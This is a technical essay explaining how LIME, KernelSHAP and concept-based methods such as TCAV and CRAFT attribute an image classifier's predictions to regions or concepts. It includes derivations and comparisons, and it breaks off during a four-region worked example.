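# Finding the image concepts a classifier relies on with LIME, KernelSHAP and related methods, and comparing the results

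## What it means to explain an image classifier by concepts

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number for each class it covers, such as "Labrador" or "police van". The network computes these numbers using learned weights, often many millions of them, and nobody can tell the reason for an output by reading the weights directly. Concept-based explanation methods describe the output in terms a person would use, such as object parts, textures or shapes. For instance, when a network labels a photograph "vehicle", the explanation might be that the wheels contributed most to that label. LIME and KernelSHAP, two general-purpose methods that hide parts of the input, can produce such explanations once someone has divided the picture into meaningful parts.

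Each explanation concerns a single number, the score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) formally defines the classifier as a function that takes an image and returns one real value. This value is usually the probability of one class or its logit, the raw number that the network computes before it converts its outputs into probabilities. The two can behave differently in a network that chooses one class out of many, because the probabilities must add up to one. Covering the evidence for a rival class can therefore raise the probability of "Labrador" without changing the Labrador logit.

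### Hiding parts of one photograph

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, uses a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar as an example. Google's Inception network gave the photograph a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". To find out why the network wrongly ranked "electric guitar" first, we use that class's probability as the score and explain the other two classes separately.

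The photograph then has to be cut into regions, sets of pixels that a program can switch on or off as a unit. Ribeiro and colleagues used an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels, so one patch might cover part of a fretboard and another a piece of fur. Switching a region off replaces its pixels with a fill, which in their case was plain grey.

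Next, the program makes many partly hidden copies of the photograph, runs the classifier on each and records the score. The regions still visible in a copy form a coalition, a term from game theory. The value function is the rule that assigns a score to every coalition, and it includes the choice of what fills the hidden regions. Even fifteen regions allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, coalitions, so with finer divisions the methods can try only a sample.

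Hiding regions in combination takes more computation than hiding one at a time and noting how far the score falls, but it can give credit to regions that the simpler method misses. Suppose that either the fretboard or the guitar's body is enough on its own to hold the score near 0.32. Hiding just one of them then changes nothing, so the simpler method rates both as worthless, even though hiding them together would wipe out the prediction.

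The result is an attribution: a list of numbers, one per region, that says how much each contributed to the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP and with it KernelSHAP, showed that LIME and several other methods all write the attribution in one form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Here M is the number of regions, zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, φᵢ is the importance of region i, φ₀ is a constant, and g(z) approximates the classifier's score for that coalition. LIME finds the φ values by fitting this formula to the recorded scores, with more weight on copies close to the original. KernelSHAP chooses the weights so that each φᵢ is the region's Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the regions could appear. The formula is a simplification because it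 gives each region one fixed number, so it cannot express that the fretboard matters only when the body is hidden.

Last, the analyst keeps the few regions with the largest values. For the guitar photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten superpixels per class and greyed out the rest. The remaining superpixels suggested that the classifier predicted "electric guitar" because of the fretboard.

### One prediction or a whole model

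That explanation is local, meaning that it covers one prediction. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) calls an explanation global if it covers a class, a set of images or the entire model. LIME and KernelSHAP are local methods, but people mostly want to learn something global from them. Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how people draw a global conclusion from local explanations. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Of 27 people who looked at ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

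The method had only highlighted patches in individual photographs. The participants inferred the rule about snow from what the patches had in common. They were right in this case, but the classifier's makers had deliberately trained it to rely on one crude cue. In general, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, a feature can be important for one prediction but not for the model as a whole, or the reverse.

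### Two senses of "concept"

Researchers use the word "concept" for two things. It can mean a region of one image that a person can name, such as a fretboard or a patch of snow. It can also mean a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that an inner layer computes between the pixels and the score. The activations for one image are a point in a space of many dimensions. If pictures with stripes tend to lie further along some direction than pictures without, that direction is a candidate for the network's "striped" concept. Researchers can then measure any picture along it, wherever the stripes are in the frame.

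*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that takes any input and returns a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A direction meets this definition if a further step converts an input's position along it into such a number. A single image region is not a concept in this sense because it gives no rule for recognizing the same thing in another image.

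Some features a model uses are not confined to one region of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain this label, because the tone covers the whole image. A direction in the network's activations might capture it. However, anyone can test a region by covering it and seeing how the score changes, without access to the inside of the network.

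The two senses nearly coincide when the same named region appears in every picture. *Found in Translation* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) studies face verification, where the score measures how similar two faces are. It uses facial landmarks to mark out areas such as the eyes, nose and mouth on every face, with 13 areas in two of its divisions and 30 in another. "Eyes" is then both a region in each photograph and a category across all of them. That region still combines colour, shape and surrounding skin, and a high value for the whole does not show which of these the network used.

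### Proposing units and scoring them

Doh and colleagues use the term "concept extraction" for the stage at which KernelSHAP, LIME and a further method, MAGE, rank those facial areas. The term can mislead, because the researchers had drawn the eyes and nose beforehand, and neither LIME nor KernelSHAP discovered them. Lundberg and Lee state that their uniqueness theorem holds for a given mapping from switches to pixels. The theorem determines how to divide credit among the regions, but not whether the regions were sensible. If nobody marks out the eyebrows, they cannot appear as a concept in the ranking, and any credit due to them goes to whatever region contains them.

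So concept extraction has two steps, proposing units and scoring them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, find the same two steps in methods that look for directions in activations. An algorithm first extracts a set of directions, and a separate calculation then estimates how much each one matters. Kůr and colleagues add another task, detection, which tests whether the network's activations carry information about a concept that a person specified in advance.

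The top-ranked concepts depend on both the image units being scored and the rule used to score them. If one team runs LIME on superpixels and another runs KernelSHAP on facial areas, their top-ranked concepts will differ even if the two scoring rules are equally good. A comparison can isolate the effect of the units or the scoring rule only by keeping the other fixed.

### From heatmaps to concepts

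When LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, the usual way to explain an image classifier was a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the pixels that most influenced the score. Heatmaps are still the most common way to show which parts of an image mattered, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025). Critics object that heatmaps show where the influential pixels are but not what the network responds to there.

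Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed an alternative, TCAV, with which concept-based explanation in the second sense begins. A user who wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" collects photographs of striped things (for some concepts 30 were enough) and a batch of random photographs. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to tell their activations apart at a chosen layer. The vector v at right angles to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector. For each zebra picture one then computes

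S = ∇h · v

where h is the zebra logit as a function of the layer's activations. S says how fast the logit rises as the activations move a little way along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive, which makes it a global measure. A heap of unrelated photographs also yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

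They also tested whether people can read concepts off heatmaps. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then used accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much each network depended on the picture itself. For cabs, all four networks used the picture more than the caption, and the TCAV scores agreed. But fifty people who looked at heatmaps from these networks correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The test covered only two kinds of heatmap, both based on gradients, so the result does not directly apply to region-based methods such as LIME.

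A larger study had more favorable results for heatmaps. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed 1,150 people a classifier's answers with or without heatmaps, then asked them to predict its answers on new pictures without heatmaps. Several of the six heatmap methods helped people spot that a husky-and-wolf classifier relied on the background, and several helped with a difficult task on plant leaves. None helped with kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. Colin and colleagues suspect that the highlighted areas of the two foxes look too much alike. Knowing that the ear matters is of little use if one cannot tell whether the network responds to a pointed tip or a broad base. Heatmaps did help less where the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more similar, but with only three datasets, something else about the fox task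 could be the cause.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, illustrate the missing information with a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a network labelled "shovel". Using their method, which extracts directions from the activations, they traced the label to two concepts that they interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants". Ski pants are common in pictures of people shovelling snow. In tests with the protocol of Colin and colleagues, CRAFT significantly improved results in two of the three scenarios.

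By then users no longer had to supply the concepts. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues had introduced ACE, which groups similar image segments from many pictures of a class and ranks the groups by TCAV score. Some of its findings match common sense, such as that the lettering on a police van is important and the asphalt under it is not. For "basketball", though, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. According to *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), current methods mostly express the activations as sparse combinations of learned directions, then score those directions with TCAV, gradients or Sobol indices (a tool from sensitivity analysis).

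An explanation based on concepts may still not be true to the model. *CRAFT* acknowledges that concepts which make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that in methods like CRAFT the network does not compute its answer from the extracted concepts, so both the importance of a concept and its location in the image are approximations. *FACE* (2025) criticizes earlier discovery methods for aiming only to reconstruct the activations and ignoring how the rest of the classifier uses them.

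### Checking a concept set

The jerseys show why agreement with human judgment is a poor test of an explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point with a photograph of a car on a road. If the network relies on the road, a correct explanation highlights the road, but a measure that rewards overlap with the car's outline will give that explanation a low score.

Two tests evaluate an explanation without human judges. The deletion test removes pixels or regions in order of claimed importance and records the classifier's score after each removal. A steep early fall, which gives a small area under the curve, counts in favour of the explanation. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and reveals the pixels or regions in the same order, so a fast rise and a large area count in the explanation's favour. Fel and colleagues later adapted both tests to concepts in activation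 space.

Such tests matter more because the methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), practitioners have no reliable way to resolve such conflicts. Methods that work on activations also give conflicting results. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), the concepts that explain a network's behaviour vary with the algorithm used to erase them.

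Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance through its own assumptions. This is persuasive for the scores themselves, but less so for the conclusions people draw from them. Whether a classifier depends on the snow or the animal in an image is a fact about the classifier, and experiments can provide evidence about it. If two methods return different concept sets for the same model, how can we tell which is closer to the truth?

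## LIME: importance as the coefficient of a local linear model

To judge which of two concept sets is closer to the truth, one first has to know what the numbers behind each ranking measure. LIME's numbers come from a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the classifier on masked versions of one picture. In the general definition by Ribeiro and colleagues, the surrogate is the model g that minimizes

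L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier's score, L is the error that g makes in imitating f on the masked images, π gives more weight to images that resemble the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The definition allows g to be a decision tree or a list of rules. In practice g is usually linear, and the importance of a region is its coefficient.

### The algorithm and its defaults

Most people run LIME from the released software package, and many keep its default settings. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, applies it to three lung-cancer classifiers with the default segmentation and the default number of masked images. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default version mathematically, and the package's documentation gives most of the same defaults.

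The program first cuts the picture into superpixels using Quickshift. This algorithm represents each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points around the areas where they are densest. Garreau and Mardaoui got about 60 superpixels per picture on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Other segmentation methods can be used, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies the choice for images of documents.

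The program then makes 1,000 masked images. For each image, it keeps each region with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and fills each hidden region with that region's mean colour. A user can pick a fixed colour instead, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) proposes photorealistic fills. The classifier returns its class probabilities for all 1,000 images. By default, the program uses this one batch to explain the five most probable classes. It fits a separate linear model for each class because, as *LIMEtree* (2020) points out, a linear surrogate can explain only one class.

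Each masked image gets a weight that depends on its distance D from the original:

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. D is the cosine distance between the image's list of switches (1 for visible, 0 for hidden) and a list of all ones. If s of the M regions are hidden, it works out as

D = 1 − √(1 − s/M)

so the weight depends only on how many regions are hidden. With a quarter of them hidden the weight is 0.87, with half it is 0.50, and with three quarters it is 0.14.

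Finally, the program fits the linear model by weighted ridge regression, which means choosing the coefficients φ that minimize

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − φ₀ − φ₁zᵢ₁ − … − φ_M zᵢ_M)² + λ‖φ‖²

Here yᵢ is the classifier's score for masked image i, zᵢⱼ is the switch for region j in that image, and ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The last term pulls the coefficients towards zero. Its strength λ is 1 by default, which is small next to a sum over 1,000 images, so at the default weights the term shrinks each coefficient by roughly 1%. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore leave the term out of their analysis.

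The user then sees the five regions with the largest positive coefficients. The default display has no minimum coefficient, so the fifth region appears even if its importance is negligible. The display omits regions that count against the class.

The software differs from the method in the 2016 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the distance between images by their pixels, used grey fill, and selected a fixed number of regions with the Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They also drew the number of visible regions at random before choosing which regions to show. This produces many images with almost all regions visible, whereas a coin flip for each region produces images with about half the regions hidden.

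### What the coefficients settle to

The 1,000 masked images are a random sample, so two runs give slightly different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients approach fixed limits as the number of images grows, and they give an exact formula for these limits. The formula implies that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. For example, if a score is the average of two networks' scores, each region's coefficient is the average of its coefficients for the two networks.

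The formula becomes short when the bandwidth is very large, so that all masked images count equally. The limit for region j is then

φⱼ = 2 (E[f | region j visible] − E[f])

where E[f] is the average score over all masked images and the other term is the average over those that show region j. The reason is simple. The coin flips are independent, so whether one region is visible carries no information about any other, and the regression can estimate each coefficient separately. In that case a coefficient equals the covariance of the switch with the score, divided by the variance of the switch. The covariance is half of E[f | region j visible] − E[f], the variance is 1/4, and dividing gives the factor of 2.

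Since each region is visible half the time, the same quantity is the average score with region j visible minus the average score with it hidden. This is the Banzhaf value from game theory, the average change in score from adding region j when every subset of the other regions counts equally. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) includes a proof that unweighted least squares always gives Banzhaf values.

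With 60 regions, the default bandwidth of 0.25 gives nearly the same result as a very large one. The masked images have 30 hidden regions on average, and weighting them by the default formula lowers that average only to about 29.2, because nearly all the images have a similar number of hidden regions and so a similar weight. The simple formula is therefore a good guide to what LIME computes at its default settings.

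For a linear classifier, one that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the limit is exact at any bandwidth:

φⱼ = sum over the pixels u in region j of wᵤ (xᵤ − bᵤ)

where wᵤ is the classifier's weight for the pixel, xᵤ its value in the picture and bᵤ its value in the fill. Revealing region j always adds this same amount to the score, whatever else is visible, so the surrogate can match the classifier perfectly. The coefficients and the constant φ₀ then add up to the score of the original picture.

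The formula also shows how an important region can get a coefficient of zero. Garreau and Mardaoui built a linear classifier with its largest weights in the lower right of the image, then ran LIME on a handwritten digit, using black to hide regions. The lower-right region was already black, so hiding it changed nothing and its coefficient was zero. Mean-colour fill creates the same problem for any patch of even colour, because replacing the patch with its own average colour changes almost nothing. With this fill, LIME might have missed the plain white snow in the wolf photographs.

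### A shape split between regions

Real classifiers respond to combinations of pixels. The simplest model of this is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel in a certain set is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the picture contains the shape and hidden pixels are replaced with black. Then hiding any part of the shape changes the score to 0.

If the whole shape lies inside one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, which is the right answer. Now suppose the shape extends over p regions. The detector returns 1 only when all p are visible, which happens with probability 1/2ᵖ, so this is the average score E[f]. Among the masked images that show one particular region of the p, the other p − 1 must still be visible, so the average score there is 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. Putting both into the large-bandwidth formula gives

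φⱼ = 2 (1/2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1/2ᵖ) = 1/2ᵖ⁻¹

For a region that contains no part of the shape, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is 0. With the default bandwidth and 60 regions, the result hardly changes. For example, when p = 2, each coefficient is about 0.51 instead of 0.50.

This derivation does not depend on the size of each part. If 99% of a wheel lies in one region and a sliver crosses into the next, both regions get about 0.5. The second region may be mostly road, but the display will highlight all of it as strongly as the wheel. If Quickshift had drawn the boundary a few pixels further out, the wheel would have scored 1 and the road 0.

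Splitting a concept across more regions also reduces its total credit, which can distort a ranking of concepts. Two regions get 0.5 each, for a total of 1, but three get 0.25 each, for a total of 0.75. Suppose a score is the average of two detectors, one for a badge that lies in a single region and one for a wheel that crosses three. The classifier depends equally on both. The explanation of an average is the average of the explanations, so the badge gets 0.5 and each part of the wheel gets 0.125. Even an analyst who adds up the wheel's parts would get only 0.375 and rank it below the badge.

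The above assumes that hidden regions are filled with black. With the default fill, which is each region's mean colour, a hidden region can still be bright enough on average to trigger the detector. Its coefficient is then near 0 even though it contains part of the shape.

An all-or-nothing detector is one extreme. With a linear classifier, at the other extreme, a small part of a shape gets only a small share of the credit. Real networks presumably fall between the two, since covering one spoke of a wheel rarely takes the score to zero. How much a misplaced boundary matters then depends on how sharply the network's score drops when parts are missing.

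### How many masked images are enough

Garreau and Mardaoui also prove how many masked images are sufficient. For a score between 0 and 1, the coefficients taken together lie within a distance ε of their limits, with probability at least 1 − η, once the number of images n satisfies

n ≥ 2²¹ · M⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · ln(8M/η) / ε²

The required number of images grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and rises very quickly as the bandwidth ν shrinks. At the default ν = 0.25, the exponent 4/ν² is 64, and e⁶⁴ is about 6 × 10²⁷. With 60 regions, an error of 0.1 and a 95% probability, the formula gives about 3 × 10⁴⁹ images, but only 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, different masked images exist. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee for a run with 1,000 images.

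The theorem gives a sufficient number of images but not necessarily the minimum, so 1,000 may still be enough. Its proof allows for weights as low as e^(−1/2ν²), or about 0.0003, the weight of a completely hidden picture, whereas typical weights are around 0.5. When Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit, using 1,000 images each time, the coefficients were close to the predicted limits.

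The standard regression formula gives a more realistic estimate. If the surrogate's prediction typically differs from the classifier's score by r, the random error in each coefficient is about 2r/√n. With r = 0.1 and n = 1,000 images, that is 0.006. An error this size leaves a dominant region in first place but can reorder regions whose importance is nearly equal. Researchers have built several variants of LIME to make its output more stable.

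### Agreement with integrated gradients

The result for linear classifiers suggests a way to avoid masking. If a network is smooth enough for a linear function to approximate it between the fill and the picture, we can compute that function's coefficients directly.

The obvious approximation uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. But a single gradient describes the network at one point only, and when a network is very confident its gradient can be close to zero. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore average the gradient along a straight path that fades the picture into its fill. With gᵤ for the average at pixel u, the linear formula becomes

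φⱼ ≈ sum over the pixels u in region j of gᵤ (xᵤ − bᵤ)

Each term in the sum is one pixel's importance according to integrated gradients, an established method for making heatmaps. So for a smooth network, LIME's coefficient for a region should be close to the sum of integrated gradients over its pixels.

To test this, they ran both methods on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour images in ten categories, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared each method's top five regions using the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five that share three regions score 0.43, while two lists of five drawn at random from 60 regions would score about 0.05.

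| Network | Images | Layers | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 |

The overlap is far above chance in every case, although the coefficients often differ considerably. It falls as the networks get deeper. The first network, where the match is almost perfect, classified only 35% of its test pictures correctly. These results date from 2021, when the three ImageNet networks were already three to five years old. If the trend continued, today's much larger classifiers would show even less agreement, but that cannot be confirmed from this experiment.

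Where the two methods agree, integrated gradients need much less computation, with 20 gradient computations per picture against LIME's 1,000 runs of the classifier. But LIME works without access to gradients, so it can also explain a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, whose score changes only in jumps. Its gradient is zero between jumps, so integrated gradients assign every region an importance of zero.

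LIME and integrated gradients also respond differently when a model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) tested this on a small digit classifier, layer by layer. The explanations from LIME and other methods that hide regions grew less and less like the originals, as they should, while those from integrated gradients changed only slightly.

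### What "local" means here

The L in LIME stands for "local". Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with a winding boundary between two classes. A straight line can't follow the whole boundary, but it can follow it closely near one point. They call the quality of that match "local fidelity" and consider it essential.

With the default settings, however, LIME hardly samples the neighbourhood of the picture. When each of 60 regions is hidden with probability 1/2, about 95% of masked images have between 22 and 38 hidden regions, and their weights fall from 0.72 to 0.29 as that number rises. The chance that a masked image has six or fewer hidden regions is about 1 in 20 billion. Under the sampling scheme in the 2016 paper, it would be more than 1 in 10.

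A LIME coefficient measures how much a region adds to the classifier's output, on average, when a random half of the other regions are masked, rather than the effect of covering that region alone in an otherwise intact photograph. The explanation is local only in that all the masked images come from one photograph.

Hiding half the patches helps LIME find concepts. The fretboard or the body of a guitar often has to support the label alone, so both get positive coefficients even when either would have been enough. But a photograph with half its patches painted over may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the coefficients partly describe how the network reacts to unusual images.

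Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured the distance in pixels and found that, on ImageNet, LIME's masked images lay about 0.7 times as far from the original as a completely black image does. Black fill would produce this ratio, since removing half of the picture's squared brightness gives √½, or 0.71. Mean-colour fill should stay closer to the original because it keeps the broad colours.

Tan and colleagues also report that at a bandwidth of 0.25 the surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's scores. They attribute this to tiny weights, which let the ridge penalty push all coefficients towards zero. But their formula computes the weights from the number of hidden regions, whereas the package's default uses cosine distance. An image with 10 of 20 regions hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ under their formula and 0.50 under the default. Their explanation therefore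 probably does not apply to LIME as most people run it.

It does explain why a smaller bandwidth would not make the default version more local. At ν = 0.05, a half-hidden image would have a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and almost no other images are available, so the regression would have almost no usable data. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the same dilemma for tabular data. With a very large bandwidth, a simple model has to imitate the classifier everywhere, while a very small one leaves only copies of the original, so no coefficient can be estimated. The paper also shows that a poor choice of bandwidth can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

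As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose changing which images the program creates. One of their versions adds slight random noise to the original picture instead of masking parts of it. This version is local in the ordinary sense, but it measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in a region, not how the score changes when the region is removed. Removing the wheel seems a more relevant test of whether the classifier needs it. Sarpong and Commey count the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that define an attribution method, and they want studies to report it.

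### What a linear surrogate cannot express

The shape detector shows how much accuracy a surrogate loses by giving each region one fixed coefficient. Because a least-squares fit always passes through the averages of its inputs and scores, the surrogate's prediction for the original picture works out to (p + 1)/2ᵖ, while the true score is 1. The surrogate's R², the share of the variation in scores that it reproduces, is p/(2ᵖ − 1).

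| Regions the shape covers | Coefficient of each | Surrogate's prediction for the original (true score 1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

With five relevant regions, the surrogate approximates the classifier poorly, even on the image it is meant to explain. It still ranks those five regions above all the others, because their coefficients are positive and the rest are zero. A low R² is therefore a reason to distrust the sizes of the coefficients, but it does not prove that the top regions are wrong.

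In other cases the ranking fails too. Suppose the score is 1 when exactly one of two regions is visible, and 0 when both or neither are. Revealing either region raises the score half the time and lowers it the other half, so its average effect is zero. LIME therefore gives both regions a coefficient of 0, even though the classifier depends on nothing else. Few real classifiers follow such a rule exactly, but whenever a region raises the score in some contexts and lowers it in others, the two effects offset each other in its coefficient.

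Even correct coefficients may not show how a classifier combines regions. The fretboard and body of a guitar each get a coefficient of 0.5 whether the classifier needs both to recognize the guitar or either one is enough. The two surrogates differ only in the constant φ₀, which is −0.25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, and the usual display of highlighted regions omits it. A user who sees both parts highlighted therefore cannot tell whether covering one of them would change the prediction.

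Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the picture. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit on the masked images and showing it to the user. The package calculates R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original picture. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) follows this advice by measuring the fit for every picture and taking it into account when interpreting LIME's maps.

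Another response is to use a more flexible surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines a curved regression model with samples drawn closer to the original, and on tabular data it imitates several classifiers significantly better than LIME does. Part of that gain may not carry over to images, where each region is either visible or hidden. A straight line can connect any two points, so a curve adds nothing for a single region, and only interactions between regions could improve the fit. *LIMEtree* uses decision trees, which can represent such interactions and cover several classes with one surrogate. A tree can represent the fretboard mattering only when the body is hidden, but it does not directly give each region the single number needed to rank concepts.

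## KernelSHAP: importance as a Shapley value

KernelSHAP fits the same linear surrogate as LIME but weights the masked images so that the coefficients equal Shapley values. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Here the participants are the image regions, and the proceeds are the classifier's score.

### Averaging over every order

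If we reveal the regions of a fully masked photograph one at a time, in random order, each region's contribution is the change in the score when it appears. This contribution depends on the order. For example, the guitar's fretboard may add little once the body is visible. The Shapley value of a region is its average contribution over all M! orders of the M regions.

Many orders lead to the same calculation, because what matters is which regions are already visible when region i appears. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula:

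φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain region i. |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the score when only those regions are visible. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) describes a simpler way to read the weights. The Shapley value of region i is the average of what it adds when a random set of the other regions is already visible, with the size of that set chosen uniformly between 0 and M − 1. With 60 regions, a tenth of the average therefore comes from pictures in which at most five of the other regions are hidden, and default LIME almost never produces such pictures.

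### The four axioms on a photograph

For a given value function, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies four axioms. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) state them for images in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*.

Efficiency requires the values to add up to the photograph's score minus the score of the fully masked picture. The guitar photograph had a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar". If the fully masked picture were plain grey and scored 0.02, the regions' values would add up to 0.30. The values therefore explain the difference between the two scores rather than the photograph's score alone.

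Symmetry requires equal values for two regions that add the same amount to every coalition, as a car's two headlights might approximately do. The null player axiom gives zero to a region that never changes the score, such as a patch of sky that the network doesn't use. A region that does change the score can also get zero. For example, if the score is 1 when exactly one of two regions is visible and 0 otherwise, both regions get a Shapley value of zero, as they do in LIME.

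Additivity means that if a score is the sum of two scores, its attribution is the sum of their attributions. The attribution for "Labrador logit minus husky logit" is therefore the Labrador logit's attribution minus the husky logit's. Logit attributions cannot be combined this way to get the attribution for a probability, because probabilities are a non-linear function of the logits.

LIME with a very large bandwidth also satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, and fails only efficiency. Nagarajan and colleagues cite the general result that, among all averages that treat contexts of the same size alike, the Shapley value is the only efficient one. Within that family, efficiency is therefore the only axiomatic reason to prefer KernelSHAP to large-bandwidth LIME.

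### The regression that returns Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee drop LIME's ridge penalty and give each masked image the weight

π = (M − 1) / ( C(M, k) · k · (M − k) )

where k is the number of visible regions and C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four regions, the weight is 0.25 for images that show one or three regions and 0.125 for images that show two.

KernelSHAP gives an image with k visible regions the same weight as one with k hidden regions, so a nearly blank image counts as much as a nearly intact one. LIME instead gives more weight to images that resemble the original. With 60 regions, about 55% of KernelSHAP's total weight lies on images with at most six regions visible or at most six hidden.

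For the blank picture and the full photograph, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that these infinite weights act as constraints. The surrogate must match the classifier's scores for both pictures exactly, so φ₀ equals the score of the blank picture and the other coefficients add up to the difference between the two scores, as the efficiency axiom requires. A program can use the constraints to eliminate two unknowns, as Lundberg and Lee suggest, or replace the infinite weights with a large constant. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) gives one million as an example.

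To see why this regression yields Shapley values, rewrite the Shapley formula as a sum over scores. The score of each image with k visible regions enters with the factor 1/(k · C(M, k)) if the image shows region i, and with −1/((M − k) · C(M, k)) if it does not. The gap between the two factors is

1/(k · C(M, k)) + 1/((M − k) · C(M, k)) = M / (k · (M − k) · C(M, k))

which is π multiplied by M/(M − 1). So the difference between two regions' Shapley values depends only on two sums. For each region, add up the scores of the masked images that show it, each multiplied by its weight π. Subtract one sum from the other and multiply by M/(M − 1).

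The regression gives the same difference. Because the coefficients must add up to a fixed total, the derivative of the weighted squared error at the minimum is the same for every coefficient. Subtracting the derivative for one region from the derivative for another and setting the result to zero gives the rule above. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives the algebra. The coefficients have the same total as the Shapley values and the same differences between regions, so they are the Shapley values.

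The idea is older than machine learning explanations. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) traces it to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988. The equality is exact only if the program scores all 2ᴹ masked images. In practice, it scores only a sample of them, and the error shrinks as the sample grows.

### Four regions and two rankings

Suppose a photograph of a bicycle has four regions. Regions 1 to 3 are parts of the bicycle and together add 0.60 to the "bicycle" score, but only when all three are visible. Region 4 is a strip of cycle path, which adds 0.18 by itself. The blank picture scores 0 and the photograph scores 0.78.

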